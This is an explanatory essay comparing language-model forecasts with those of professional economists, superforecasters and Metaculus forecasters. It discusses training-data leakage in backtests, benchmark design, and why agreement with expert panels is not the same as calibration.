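Language models forecast the economy about as accurately as professional economists, and by mid-2026 the best AI systems had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions about world events. The evidence from contests on future events is stronger, because in the economic studies the models' training data may have included some of the outcomes, and at least one study's prompts included the experts' earlier forecasts.

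Forecasts, unlike answers to an opinion poll, can be checked against the outcome. Suppose a panel of experts expects unemployment of 4.5% next year, a model expects 4.4%, and the rate turns out to be 5.2%. The model and the panel differ by only 0.1 points, but the model missed by 0.8 points and the panel by 0.7. With an opinion poll, researchers could measure only the gap between the model and the panel. Knowing the outcome also lets them tell whether a model that disagrees with the experts is more or less accurate than they are.

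### Accuracy in the economic surveys

*Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (Bybee, 2023), an early study, examined the direction of a model's expectations rather than the size of its errors. Bybee asked GPT-3.5 whether each of 300 *Wall Street Journal* headlines per month from 1984 to 2021 would raise or lower inflation, growth and other quantities. He combined the answers into an index of how far "increase" outnumbered "decrease". The index had a correlation of 0.26 with revisions in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the correlation was significant for 11 of 13 economic series.

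Bybee argues that the model also shares the forecasters' biases, above all their tendency to react too little to news. But his test uses the forecasters' errors rather than the model's, so it shows that the forecasters hadn't fully used the information in the headlines, not that GPT-3.5 under-reacts. His evidence on stocks is more direct. Later returns tended to be lower when the index was optimistic about the stock market, as they also tend to be when surveyed investors are optimistic.

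In *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, Hansen, Horton and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o mini for numerical forecasts. They took panelists' names from the Philadelphia Fed's acknowledgments, looked up their education, jobs and employers, and had the model play each panelist in every quarter from 1999 to 2023. The prompt also included the economic data available at the time and the real panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter. The table compares the average size of the errors made by the median simulated forecaster and the median real one.

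| | One quarter ahead, 1999–2023: model / panel | Four quarters ahead, 1999–2023: model / panel | One quarter ahead, 2024: model / panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment (points) | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Consumer price inflation (points) | 2.36 / 2.14 | 2.03 / 2.06 | 1.25 / 0.95 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate (points) | 0.53 / 0.43 | 1.15 / 1.21 | 0.37 / 0.17 |
| Real GDP (billions of dollars) | 170 / 209 | 524 / 568 | 138 / 152 |

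Hansen and colleagues conclude that the model is often more accurate than the experts because it extracts the experts' knowledge from their past forecasts and leaves out their biases. When the researchers removed the panelists' characteristics, the recent data and the panel's earlier medians, the model's error for real GDP rose by 53% four quarters ahead and became more than seven times as large for the current quarter. So the model was updating the experts' forecasts rather than forecasting from scratch. A simple statistical rule with the same inputs might do as well, but the study doesn't compare the model with one.

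In Europe, the model and the experts were more evenly matched. *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) replicated 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, from 2013 to 2025. GPT-4o answered each round 2,368 times, each time using a different persona (a short description of an invented expert). The prompt also included the central bank's latest press release and a summary of economic conditions at the time. Up to 2023, the median persona and the median human expert had the same average error in about half of the 16 comparisons, and each was more accurate in half of the rest. The largest gap was in forecasts of growth two years ahead, where the average error was 0.6 percentage points for the model and 0.9 for the experts.

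Iadisernia and Camassa report that every difference between the model's and the humans' win rates was significant at the 1% level. That can't be right for current-year inflation, where the model won 29% of the time, the humans won 28%, and the rest were ties.

### Could the models have known the outcomes?

The main weakness of a backtest, in which a model forecasts events that have already happened, is that the model may partly reproduce the outcome from its training data. For example, a model's training text from 2023 probably includes the 2009 unemployment rate, which could affect its forecast of that rate from the standpoint of 2008. Hansen and colleagues told the model to ignore later information, but this may not work, because nobody can check which parts of its training influenced a forecast.

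Hansen and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o mini remembered the outcomes by giving it only the date and asking for the actual value of each series. Its answers for real GDP were 38 times as far off as its forecasts for the current quarter, and the researchers conclude that memory doesn't explain the model's accuracy. But official GDP levels change whenever statisticians move to a newer base year, so a model that remembered a later edition of the figures would miss by a wide margin. Series without this problem gave a different result. The middle column below shows the published error ratios multiplied by the model's forecast errors.

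| Average error for the current quarter, in points | Model's forecast with all data | Model's recall from the date alone | Human panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Consumer price inflation | 1.84 | 2.01 | 1.98 |

Given only a date, the model came closer to the unemployment rate than the professionals did with all the data they had in that quarter, so it was clearly drawing on a good deal of memorized information. It was not relying on recall alone, because its unemployment forecast errors grew from 0.31 points for the current quarter to 0.91 a year ahead, and pure recall would have been about equally accurate at both distances. However, its lead over the professionals a year ahead was only 0.03 points, which even a little leaked knowledge could produce.

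Testing a model on events after its knowledge cutoff keeps it from recalling the outcomes. For 1999 to 2023, GPT-4o mini's median forecast one quarter ahead was more accurate than the panel's on 16 of 22 series. For 2024, which its training data don't cover, it was more accurate on seven. The drop is what one would expect if memory had helped with the earlier forecasts, but one year has too few quarters to rule out chance.

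The current-quarter forecast errors the study reports for 2024 look wrong. The model's average error for real GDP is $0.12 billion, compared with $118 billion for the panel, and its error is zero for eight other series. Nobody can forecast GDP that precisely before the quarter has ended, so the actual figures probably leaked into the prompts or the scoring.

GPT-4o did better in the European survey after its October 2023 training cutoff. Across six rounds from 2024 and 2025, its median had the smaller error in four of eight comparisons, the experts' median had the smaller error in two, and two were ties. For current-year inflation, GPT-4o missed by 0.10 percentage points and the experts by 0.01. Six rounds are too few to establish which is better, but GPT-4o's accuracy did not generally collapse after the cutoff.

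Using private data is another way to avoid the problem. *CFOs Meet LLMs* had GPT-5.4 predict how optimistic individual chief financial officers had said they were about the US economy, using 6,075 survey responses from 2002 to 2025. The survey's organizers never published individual answers, so the model can't have memorized them, but its training data could still have included how the economy later fared. An informal check of early 2020 found no drop in the model's optimism just before the pandemic. This is reassuring, but the check covers only one quarter, and the study tests whether a model can predict executives' opinions, not whether those opinions were right.

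Memory also affects claims that models beat superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out that several papers making this claim rely on questions whose answers were already known.

### Why simulated panels barely disagree

The simulated European panel was almost unanimous. In a typical round, the standard deviation of forecasts for next year's inflation was 0.041 points among the personas and 0.243 among the human experts. For most variables and horizons, the middle half of the 2,368 personas gave exactly the same number.

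Disagreement among forecasters, which researchers sometimes use as a rough guide to uncertainty, would have greatly understated both panels' errors here, especially those of the model's personas. The model's median forecast of next year's inflation missed by 0.95 points on average, about 23 times the spread among the personas. The experts' median missed by 1.00 points, about four times their own spread. Neither spread is a stated confidence. The European survey does ask its panelists for probabilities, but Iadisernia and Camassa leave the comparison of those to future work.

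Disagreement among the simulated American panelists is harder to judge, because the standard deviations Hansen and colleagues report appear to pool all the forecasts from 25 years and so would mostly reflect how much the economy changed over that time. *CFOs Meet LLMs* describes the simulated forecasts as more concentrated than the human ones in most cases, based on Hansen and colleagues' charts for individual quarters.

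The personas added little accuracy. Iadisernia and Camassa also ran GPT-4o 100 times per round without any persona, and the average error changed by 0.01 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.31). Hansen and colleagues found that errors four quarters ahead were 6% larger on average when they removed the panelists' characteristics. The increase was about 3% without real consumer spending, an erratic series. Most of the differences for individual series were not statistically significant.

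Giving a model a respondent's past answers works much better than giving it a biography. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, the simulated executives' answers were 75% as spread out as the real ones in an average quarter. The figure was 90% for executives whose earlier survey answers were in the prompt but only 26% for first-time respondents, even though the prompt described their company in detail. Part of the improvement comes from copying each person's usual level of optimism, but the model's predictions still helped to explain an executive's answer after the researchers controlled for the previous one.

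### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Models can't recall the answers in contests about future events, because the answers don't exist when the models respond. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which poses 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half the questions are based on data series, such as the question of whether a measure of expected inflation will be higher in a year, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

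In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 was the best model, with a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. A year earlier, the typical member of the public had ranked second to the superforecasters, but had since dropped to 22nd.

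GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered no questions in common, since the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. The institute compares them using other models that took part in several rounds, and adjusts each score for question difficulty. This works if those models stay equally good over time. But their knowledge becomes outdated, so they may do worse on later questions. A new model would then look better by comparison, and its adjusted score would be too favorable relative to the superforecasters'.

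By July 2026, AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were too, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for news and combines the forecasts of several models, so its score doesn't show how well a chatbot would do answering a single prompt. The institute also cautions that the superforecaster predictions are old, and it planned to collect new ones in the fall.

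Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, collected objections from superforecasters. One respondent, quoted in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, noted that with enough systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Others said that many questions reward access to data more than judgment, and the models did do best on questions of that kind. In April 2026, superforecasters still led on the market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, Cassi's system had passed them on the market questions too.

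The market questions have a more serious flaw, which is that models on the main leaderboard may see the current market forecast. Bastani and colleagues themselves reported that GPT-4.5 mostly repeated it. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and were identical on 26 of 122 questions. Since market prices are usually accurate, a model can get an excellent score by copying them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used the price as the benchmark instead. As of August 11, 442 of ForecastBench's 527 entrants had done worse than the price they saw, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

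Models also had access to expert answers in the economic surveys, where the prompt included the panel's last forecast, and in the climate tests with web search, where the model could find the IPCC's printed label. A model with access to the experts' answer will score about as well as the experts. To find out what the model adds, researchers have to hide that answer or measure the improvement over it.

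### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

In the FutureEval tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions doesn't affect which bots are chosen.

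For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 70%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about -15. A score of zero means the two were equally accurate. The table combines scores from Metaculus with those Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

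| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | -11.3 | -21.8 to -0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | -8.9 | -18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | -17.7 | -28.3 to -7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | -20.0 | -28.6 to -11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | -1.25 | -4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | -0.26 | about -6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of -20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of -0.26 means about 0.3% less. The last interval in the table is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson gives for the summer result. It is wider than the spring interval, so the summer score is weaker evidence that the teams are equally good, even though it is closer to zero. The true difference could be about six points in either direction.

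The professional team was more accurate than the bot team on 64% of the 99 spring questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots did better on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, although these groups are small.

In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Adding more bots to a team didn't help, as a team of all 274 scored -12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the ten best bots.

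The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, in which bots and people compete on one leaderboard. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that Preseen, an AI forecasting company he works with, came third in spring 2026. On August 20, a bot called laertes led the summer edition with 661 points, and the best human had 621. De Neufville had written a year earlier that models couldn't compete with the best people. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports that by July a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won the cup. With many entrants, first place depends partly on luck, so the team contest is the better measure of average skill.

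None of these scores isolates calibration, because each also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. The bots' probabilities also differ from a model's raw stated confidence. Metaculus's own bots submit a combination of five forecasts per question, and bot makers disagree about whether to adjust the result afterward. In the test mentioned earlier, models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave their own probabilities on prediction-market questions, and their calibration varied widely. A chatbot user therefore can't rely on the tournament results to judge whether a stated "80% likely" is well calibrated.

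Superforecasters and Metaculus professionals are also generalists, unlike the economists and climate scientists in the earlier comparisons. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) will allow a comparison with specialists. It lists forecasts of political events by an expert panel, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, but the experts forecast only six events.

### When the best forecasters are wrong together

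Superforecasters are a demanding benchmark on average, but they have done badly at predicting AI progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI specialists came closer but were also too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

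A model that matched the superforecasters would also have answered $90 billion, and a researcher who compared it only with them would have recorded no error. Models could easily repeat the superforecasters' mistake, since their training data contain the same forecasts and commentary. Kauk found that some models cite surveys and experts when they explain their own estimates of AI risk.

Predictions about AI revenue, benchmarks and capabilities all depend on how fast the technology improves, so one misjudgment can make dozens of them wrong. Eighteen months of AI forecasts are therefore closer to a single test than to a long record, and Todd's results don't show that superforecasters have lost their skill. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, was too cautious. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached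 94% by September.

Extending a trend worked somewhat better for AI forecasting itself. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues drew a straight line through the ForecastBench scores and estimated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Their institute announced likely parity in July 2026, four months before the central estimate and within the interval. The statistician Nate Silver had expected parity to take 10 to 15 years.

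## What can agreement with experts show about calibration?

Agreement with experts shows that a model can report what experts think. It is only indirect evidence of calibration, because calibration depends on what turns out to be true, while a survey records what experts believed when they answered it.

### A perfect match that is 30 points overconfident

Suppose a panel votes on ten propositions, 80% of the experts agree with each one, and five later prove true. A model that states 80% confidence in each proposition matches the panel exactly. But only half of the propositions were true, so the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The table compares this model with two others.

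| Stated confidence | Average distance from the agreement share | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all ten | 0 points | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 50% on all ten | 30 points | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% on the five true ones, 20% on the five false ones | 35 points | 0.15 | 0.025 |

The model closest to the panel has the worst Brier score, and the one furthest from it has the best. If a researcher had used the panel's most common answer to each question as the answer key, all ten of the first model's answers would have counted as correct, and the model would have seemed underconfident by 20 points.

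The experts may not have been overconfident. If those who agreed had each given the propositions a 55% chance of being true, and those who disagreed had given them 30%, the panel's average estimate would have been 50%, which is how often the propositions proved true. The model went wrong by treating the share of experts who agreed as a probability.

Expert opinion also differed from the outcome when economists predicted a recession in 2023. Fortune (2022) reported in June that nearly 70% of the macroeconomists surveyed by the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago expected a US recession to start in 2023. The NBER, whose committee dates US recessions, lists none after the one that ended in April 2020. A model that agreed with the majority would also have been wrong.

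The 70% was a share of economists, not the probability they gave to a recession. In the December round of the survey, the Clark Center (2022) asked for the most likely starting quarter of the next recession. In *FT-IGM December Macroeconomists Survey*, Chinn (2022) reports that 48% of respondents chose the first half of 2023. An economist could choose that period while giving it only a one-in-three chance, if every other period seemed less likely. Chinn also cites the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which put the chance of falling GDP at 47.2% for the first quarter of 2023 and 49.4% for the second. Unlike the similar 48%, these two figures are probabilities that researchers can score against what happened.

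### When does it make sense to defer to experts?

Many survey questions will have no clear outcome for decades, or ever. In the survey behind *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, such as credit cards and electricity. The institute won't score the answers, because it considers the question inherently subjective. On such questions, informed opinion may be the best evidence available, and users should want a reason before they trust a model whose answers differ from it.

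Suppose that on some kind of yes-or-no question, the majority of experts is right 75% of the time and a model 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right and the model wrong on 0.75 × 0.40 = 30% of questions, and the reverse is true on 0.25 × 0.60 = 15%. When the two disagree, the majority is therefore right two times out of three. If the model were also right 75% of the time, each would be right in half of their disagreements.

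The case for deferring to experts depends on their track record on questions that have been answered. The case is weaker for world events, which the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. For questions that never resolve, researchers have to rely on the experts' record on similar questions, and a good record may not carry over. For example, economists who are reliable about the effects of a tariff may still be poor at predicting when the next recession will start.

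A large majority is stronger evidence if its members reached their views separately. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that someone who would agree with a guru no matter what adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. Suppose 32 of 40 experts agree with a proposition, each expert is right 60% of the time, and the proposition seemed equally likely to be true or false beforehand. If all 40 judged independently, the odds in favor are 1.5²⁴, or about 17,000 to 1. If the 32 had copied one colleague and the other eight had copied another, the same 80% agreement would reflect only one independent judgment on each side, and the odds would be even.

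Goldman's argument about followers also applies to language models. A model trained on economists' writing partly reproduces their views, so its agreement with them adds little to the evidence that the economists are right.

A model could match the average credence of a perfectly calibrated panel and still be miscalibrated, usually because it is too cautious. Experts who think independently may still have seen the same evidence, and the average doesn't reflect whether they have. Suppose two experts each give 80% to a proposition that started at 50%. If they read the same study, 80% is still the right figure. If they read two independent studies, each study multiplies the odds by four, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. The average of their answers is 80% in both cases. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* cites a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging well-calibrated forecasts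 in this way produces miscalibrated ones.

The economists who expected a recession in 2023 shared much of their evidence. Chinn noted that forecasters expected long-term interest rates to stay below short-term ones for five quarters, longer than before the recessions of 2001 or 2007. Economists often treat this pattern as a warning of recession. If many of those who expected a recession relied on it, their forecasts were far from independent, and they could all have been wrong for the same reason.

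Philosophers disagree about what people should do when someone equally capable and well informed reaches a different conclusion. Adam Elga has defended the equal-weight view, which holds that each person should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own. Thomas Kelly objects that the original evidence still counts, so the person who assessed it better has less reason to change their opinion. If Kelly is right, users need to see a model's reasons, because its stated confidence alone doesn't show how well it assessed the evidence.

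Ned Hall distinguishes experts who have more information from experts who are better at analyzing it. This distinction suggests when a model should depart from a panel. If the panelists are the better analysts but voted a year ago, the best guide is what they would think if they knew the facts that have emerged since. A model with newer information could then be right to disagree with their recorded votes.

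### How 23% of a panel became a 23% chance

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its AI panel and mistakenly reported a predicted share of experts as a probability. The question described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves difficult research problems. In the rapid one, it can write a prize-worthy novel, match or outperform any freelance software engineer, and do years of research in days, weeks or months.

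The survey then asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI progress. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute plans to settle the question by polling the panel, or a similar one, in December 2030.

The report presented this as a 23% chance that the state of AI would most closely match the rapid scenario. A footnote described the question in a third way, as asking for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that these are three different questions.

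Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panelists to choose "rapid" if rapid progress happens and 20% if it doesn't.

| Question | Where it appeared | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | Main text | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | Footnote, as titotal interprets it | 23% |
| What percentage of panelists will choose "rapid"? | Survey | 36% |

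The last answer is the average of the two possible shares, weighted by their probabilities: 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. It is her best answer if the institute scores her by squared error, as titotal reports it does. Under absolute error, her best answer would be 20%.

Her first two answers are the same only because she trusts the panel's most common vote to be right. In titotal's example, the panel as a whole has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The second answer then becomes 36% as well.

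Readers can therefore infer little from the published 23% about how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. An expert who answered 23%, and expected the share to be 90% if progress was rapid and 20% if it was not, would give rapid progress only a 4% chance. An expert who expected 60% and 10% instead would give it a 26% chance. Some respondents probably also answered the wrong question, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, said that he had.

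Yarrow Bouchard first noticed the problem, and titotal helped persuade the institute to correct it. The institute changed the wording in three places, and the report now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* had repeated the original interpretation, that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

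The institute defended asking about a future vote by arguing that it can score the answers, whereas people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid. Its researcher Ezra Karger also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's results. titotal considered both points fair but thought the survey should also have asked for the experts' own probability.

Another 23% in the same report is the share of experts whose median forecast was that AI would score at least 90% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030. This figure does measure agreement, but it isn't a probability either. An expert with a median forecast of 85% would not count toward it, yet might have thought a score of 90% quite likely. Models reached 94% by September 2026, so the minority's forecast came true at least four years early.

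The Forecasting Research Institute used a clearer format in spring 2026. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked panelists how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, a median year of 2050.

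However, the heading above these results gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", which leaves out both the panel and the condition. An expert with exactly these answers would put the chance of a panel majority by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. If that expert also gave the median answer of a 75% chance by 2065, the overall chance would reach 50% only around 2057.

Votes also omit much of the experts' uncertainty. For many numerical questions, the AI panel's members give a range as well as a central forecast, which lets the institute split the total variance into two parts:

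total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between experts' forecasts

Across these questions, differences between experts accounted for 51% of the variance, and uncertainty within each expert's forecast accounted for the other 49%. A model that reproduced only the differences between experts would therefore give a range about 71% as wide as their full uncertainty warrants (the square root of 0.51). Votes alone can't show the uncertainty within each expert's forecast. The Clark Center's panelists also rate their confidence, but a rating from 1 to 10 can't be converted into a range.

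### How well does a panel represent the experts?

When a panel is meant to represent a larger profession, the share of panelists who agree has a sampling error. If 80% of 40 panelists agree, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/40) = 0.063, or about 6 percentage points. The share in the whole profession could plausibly be from 65% to 90%, so a model that estimated 70% might be right about economists in general.

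The most common vote can also change from one sample to the next. If 45% of a profession would choose Agree and 35% Uncertain, Agree would fail to lead in about a quarter of random panels of 40. A match rate therefore depends partly on who was on the panel. This doesn't matter if the aim is only to predict the votes of those 40 people.

These calculations assume a random sample, which expert panels aren't. According to Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels*, the panelists all hold senior posts at top American and European research universities. Ten institutions account for 89 of the 179 economists in Gürdal and Torul's data. Adding more economists from the same departments would reduce the standard error without making the panel more representative.

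Of the AI panel's experts, 40% come from computer science, 35% from policy, 15% from industry and 10% from economics. A different mix could have produced different averages, but the Forecasting Research Institute reweighted the sample to match a broader list of experts and found that its main conclusions held. People can also drop out, and the number of completed surveys fell by 23% between the first and second rounds.

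Abstentions add uncertainty that a larger panel wouldn't remove. Suppose 80% of the economists who vote agree with a proposition and 17.9% of the panel abstains, which is the average abstention rate in Gürdal and Torul's data. If the abstainers had voted, the share agreeing could have been anywhere from 66%, if none of them agreed, to 84%, if all of them did.

Opinions also change. The AI panel answered the question about AI's impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. Among experts who took part both times, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice moved up from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". A model that answered "century" both times would have matched the superforecasters' most common choice only in the second survey.

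Some older questions refer to conditions that no longer exist. One Clark Center statement is about the growth of Medicare and Medicaid spending "under current policy", and another compares proposals by President Obama and Governor Romney. The prompt that Gürdal and Torul published doesn't give the date of the poll. A model could therefore assess today's policy correctly and still be marked wrong, because the economists voted on the policy of a decade earlier.

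### What if the model has already seen the survey?

If a survey was in the training data, a model may match the experts only because it remembers their answers. Suppose a model has memorized the votes on a fifth of the questions and matches the panel on half of the others. Its match rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, close to the average in the economists' polls. On new questions, it would match the panel only 50% of the time.

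A model that recalls the experts' votes gives enough to a user who only wants the poll result. But its recall is little evidence of how well it would assess a new proposition, and the same is true when a model copies an IPCC label it found by web search.

Gürdal and Torul tested for a jump in errors at the knowledge cutoff and also measured how closely each model's explanation resembled the wording of the question. They reasoned that a model with nothing relevant to recall might restate the question instead. After the cutoff, this similarity rose for Gemini 1.5 Pro, though not significantly, and fell by 0.047 for Claude 3 Haiku (p < 0.01). They interpret the results as further evidence that models differ in how much they rely on recall.

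However, a model's use of the question's wording may not reliably show whether it is relying on memory. A model could repeat a memorized argument without using the question's words, or use fewer of them because its explanation was off topic. Comparing the explanations with the panelists' published comments would be more informative. If a model often gave the same unusual reasons as the panelists on old polls but not on new ones, it would probably be recalling those reasons.

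Even a match on a new poll would show only that the model can predict expert opinion. The economists could still be wrong, as most of them were when they predicted a recession for 2023.

### A better study

A better study would use questions whose expert answers no model can have seen. Researchers could add new propositions to an existing survey and collect the models' answers before publishing the votes. Each prompt should include the date and the background information the experts received. Researchers should turn off web search or save the pages it returns.

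The experts would give a vote and a probability that the proposition is true. The models would respond to three requests, each in a new session so that one answer can't influence the next.

| Request to the model | Compare the answer with | Score | When the score is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| What percentage of experts will choose each option? | The panel's votes | Distance between the two distributions | When the survey closes |
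| How likely is the proposition to be true? | The outcome | Brier score and calibration error | On a date set in advance |
| What are the reasons for that probability? | The evidence available at the time | Ratings by specialists who don't know the panel's votes | Within weeks |

In the example of the ten propositions, a model could estimate that 80% of experts agree and give its own credence as 50%. Its estimate of the panel's opinion would be correct, and its credence would be well calibrated to whether the propositions are true. A single question about the model's "confidence" can't elicit both estimates.

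The distance in the first row could be half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual percentages. If a model predicts 50% Agree, 40% Uncertain and 10% Disagree, and the votes are 45%, 35% and 20%, the distance is (5 + 5 + 10)/2 = 10 points. That would be a good result, because with 40 voters, even a prediction that matched the exact shares in the whole profession would miss by about 9 points on average due to sampling error. Researchers should also report how well simple guesses do, such as an even split across the options or the average result of past polls.

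For scenarios that people may interpret differently, titotal's proposal would separate beliefs about the world from beliefs about how a panel will vote. For each scenario, respondents would estimate (1) the probability that it will happen, (2) the chance that it will be the panel's most common choice, and (3) the share of the panel that would choose it if it really happened. Researchers could ask models the same questions. A later panel vote could settle the second question and, for the scenario that seems to have happened, the third. The first would record what each respondent believes.

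The specialists' ratings would be most useful where a model disagrees with the experts. They could help show whether the model used newer facts, misread the proposition or made some other mistake. The specialists wouldn't know how the panel had voted, so they couldn't rate a reason lower just because it led to an answer few panelists chose.

Measuring calibration takes many outcomes. In the example, if 80% were the right probability, five or fewer of the ten propositions would still be true by chance about 3% of the time. Smaller errors are much harder to detect. If a model states 80% and its claims come true 70% of the time, researchers would need about 140 independent outcomes for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. They would need more if the questions all concerned the same economy in the same year, because one shock could change many of the answers.

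Researchers could get some results early by asking about several dates, as the AI panel does with forecasts for 2027, 2030 and 2040. They would also have to write down in advance how they will judge each outcome. When measuring calibration, they would have to leave out propositions about what *should* happen.

Once enough outcomes are known, researchers could check whether the models whose probabilities were closest to the experts' also had the best Brier scores. If so, agreement with experts would be a reasonable substitute for measuring accuracy on similar questions that can't be settled. The models would probably be obsolete by then, but researchers could repeat the comparison with newer ones to see whether the relationship still holds.
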